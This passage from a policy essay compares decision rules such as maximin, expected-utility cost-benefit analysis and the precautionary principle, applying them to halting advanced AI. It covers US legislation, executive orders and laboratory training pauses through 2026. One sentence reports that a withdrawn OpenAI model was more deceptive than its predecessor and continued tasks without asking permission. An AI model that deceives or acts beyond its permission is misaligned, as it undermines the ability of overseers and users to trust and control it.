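Even if the duty exists, it is a duty to regulate, and a state might meet it by requiring safety tests. The right to life also protects patients who might die waiting for treatments that advanced AI could have found. Lawyers would have to weigh those deaths against an uncertain risk of extinction, and they would face the same disagreements about probabilities and losses that divide decision theorists.

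### Cost-benefit analysis in American agencies

US federal agencies usually have to compare the costs and benefits of their rules. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) wants them to do the same for catastrophic risks, including those from AI. He proposes amending Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, and rejects both maximin and the precautionary principle.

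He gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious flaw that the trials missed. Maximin would keep it off the market, but the case doesn't meet Rawls's conditions, and neither does Harsanyi's flight to Chicago. Phillips-Robins has a better argument about pandemics, where no available policy rules out the worst case, so maximin can't help an official choose among the policies. The same is true of AI if every halt might fail.

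He doesn't fully trust the numbers. When an estimate depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, he wants agencies to add a rigorous qualitative argument. He would also forbid them to ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary cut-off, which would rule out the one-in-a-thousand limit that might make leximin workable.

Quantifying doesn't have to make an agency less cautious. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of extinction, $600 trillion. At that figure, the benefits of a $1 trillion rule exceed its cost if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than one in 600. A halt that reduced a 10% risk to 5% would be worth $30 trillion.

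His amendment is still only a proposal. The budget office issued a revised circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version.

### What governments and laboratories had done by December 2026

No government has halted the development of more capable AI. Both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill are in committee. In September, the Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

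The bipartisan Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That puts the burden of proof on the government, which would struggle to show that a danger nobody has observed is imminent. The Trump administration relies mainly on voluntary measures. The Standard notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that since June developers have been able to share models with the government before release through a voluntary process.

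Companies have done more, mostly after incidents. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It paused again in September and then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and continued tasks without asking permission. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom.

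These pauses depend on each company's goodwill. OpenAI says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had proposed an international authority to inspect, audit and restrict the most powerful systems. The limits on superintelligence that the company proposed in November 2026 leave open how they would be enforced. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls them "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

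| Rule | What it asks for | Nearest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | A halt at any p, as long as the halt protects people | The Sanders–Casar pause, which ends once rules exist |
| Worst case over a range | A halt until even the pessimistic estimates are low | The 2025 Statement's demand for scientific consensus |
| Ruin principle | Near-certainty of safety before each step | OpenAI's safety cases, with a lower standard and its own judges |
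| Expected utility | A decision that changes with the estimated risk | Company pauses and reviews before each stage |
| Rio wording | No excuse from uncertainty alone | Voluntary sharing of models |

No government or laboratory appears to have defended its policy by appealing to maximin. OpenAI has said something similar, that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but the company treats this as a limit on how it builds. A follower of maximin would stop building, because any way of building superintelligence might end in loss of control. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, came closer to the rule in a statement supporting the Sanders–Casar bill. He wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times.

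OpenAI paused when evidence of danger appeared, and it ended the August pause after strengthening its research environments and expanding monitoring. Under maximin, it would have had no reason to resume, since no safeguard brings the risk to exactly zero.
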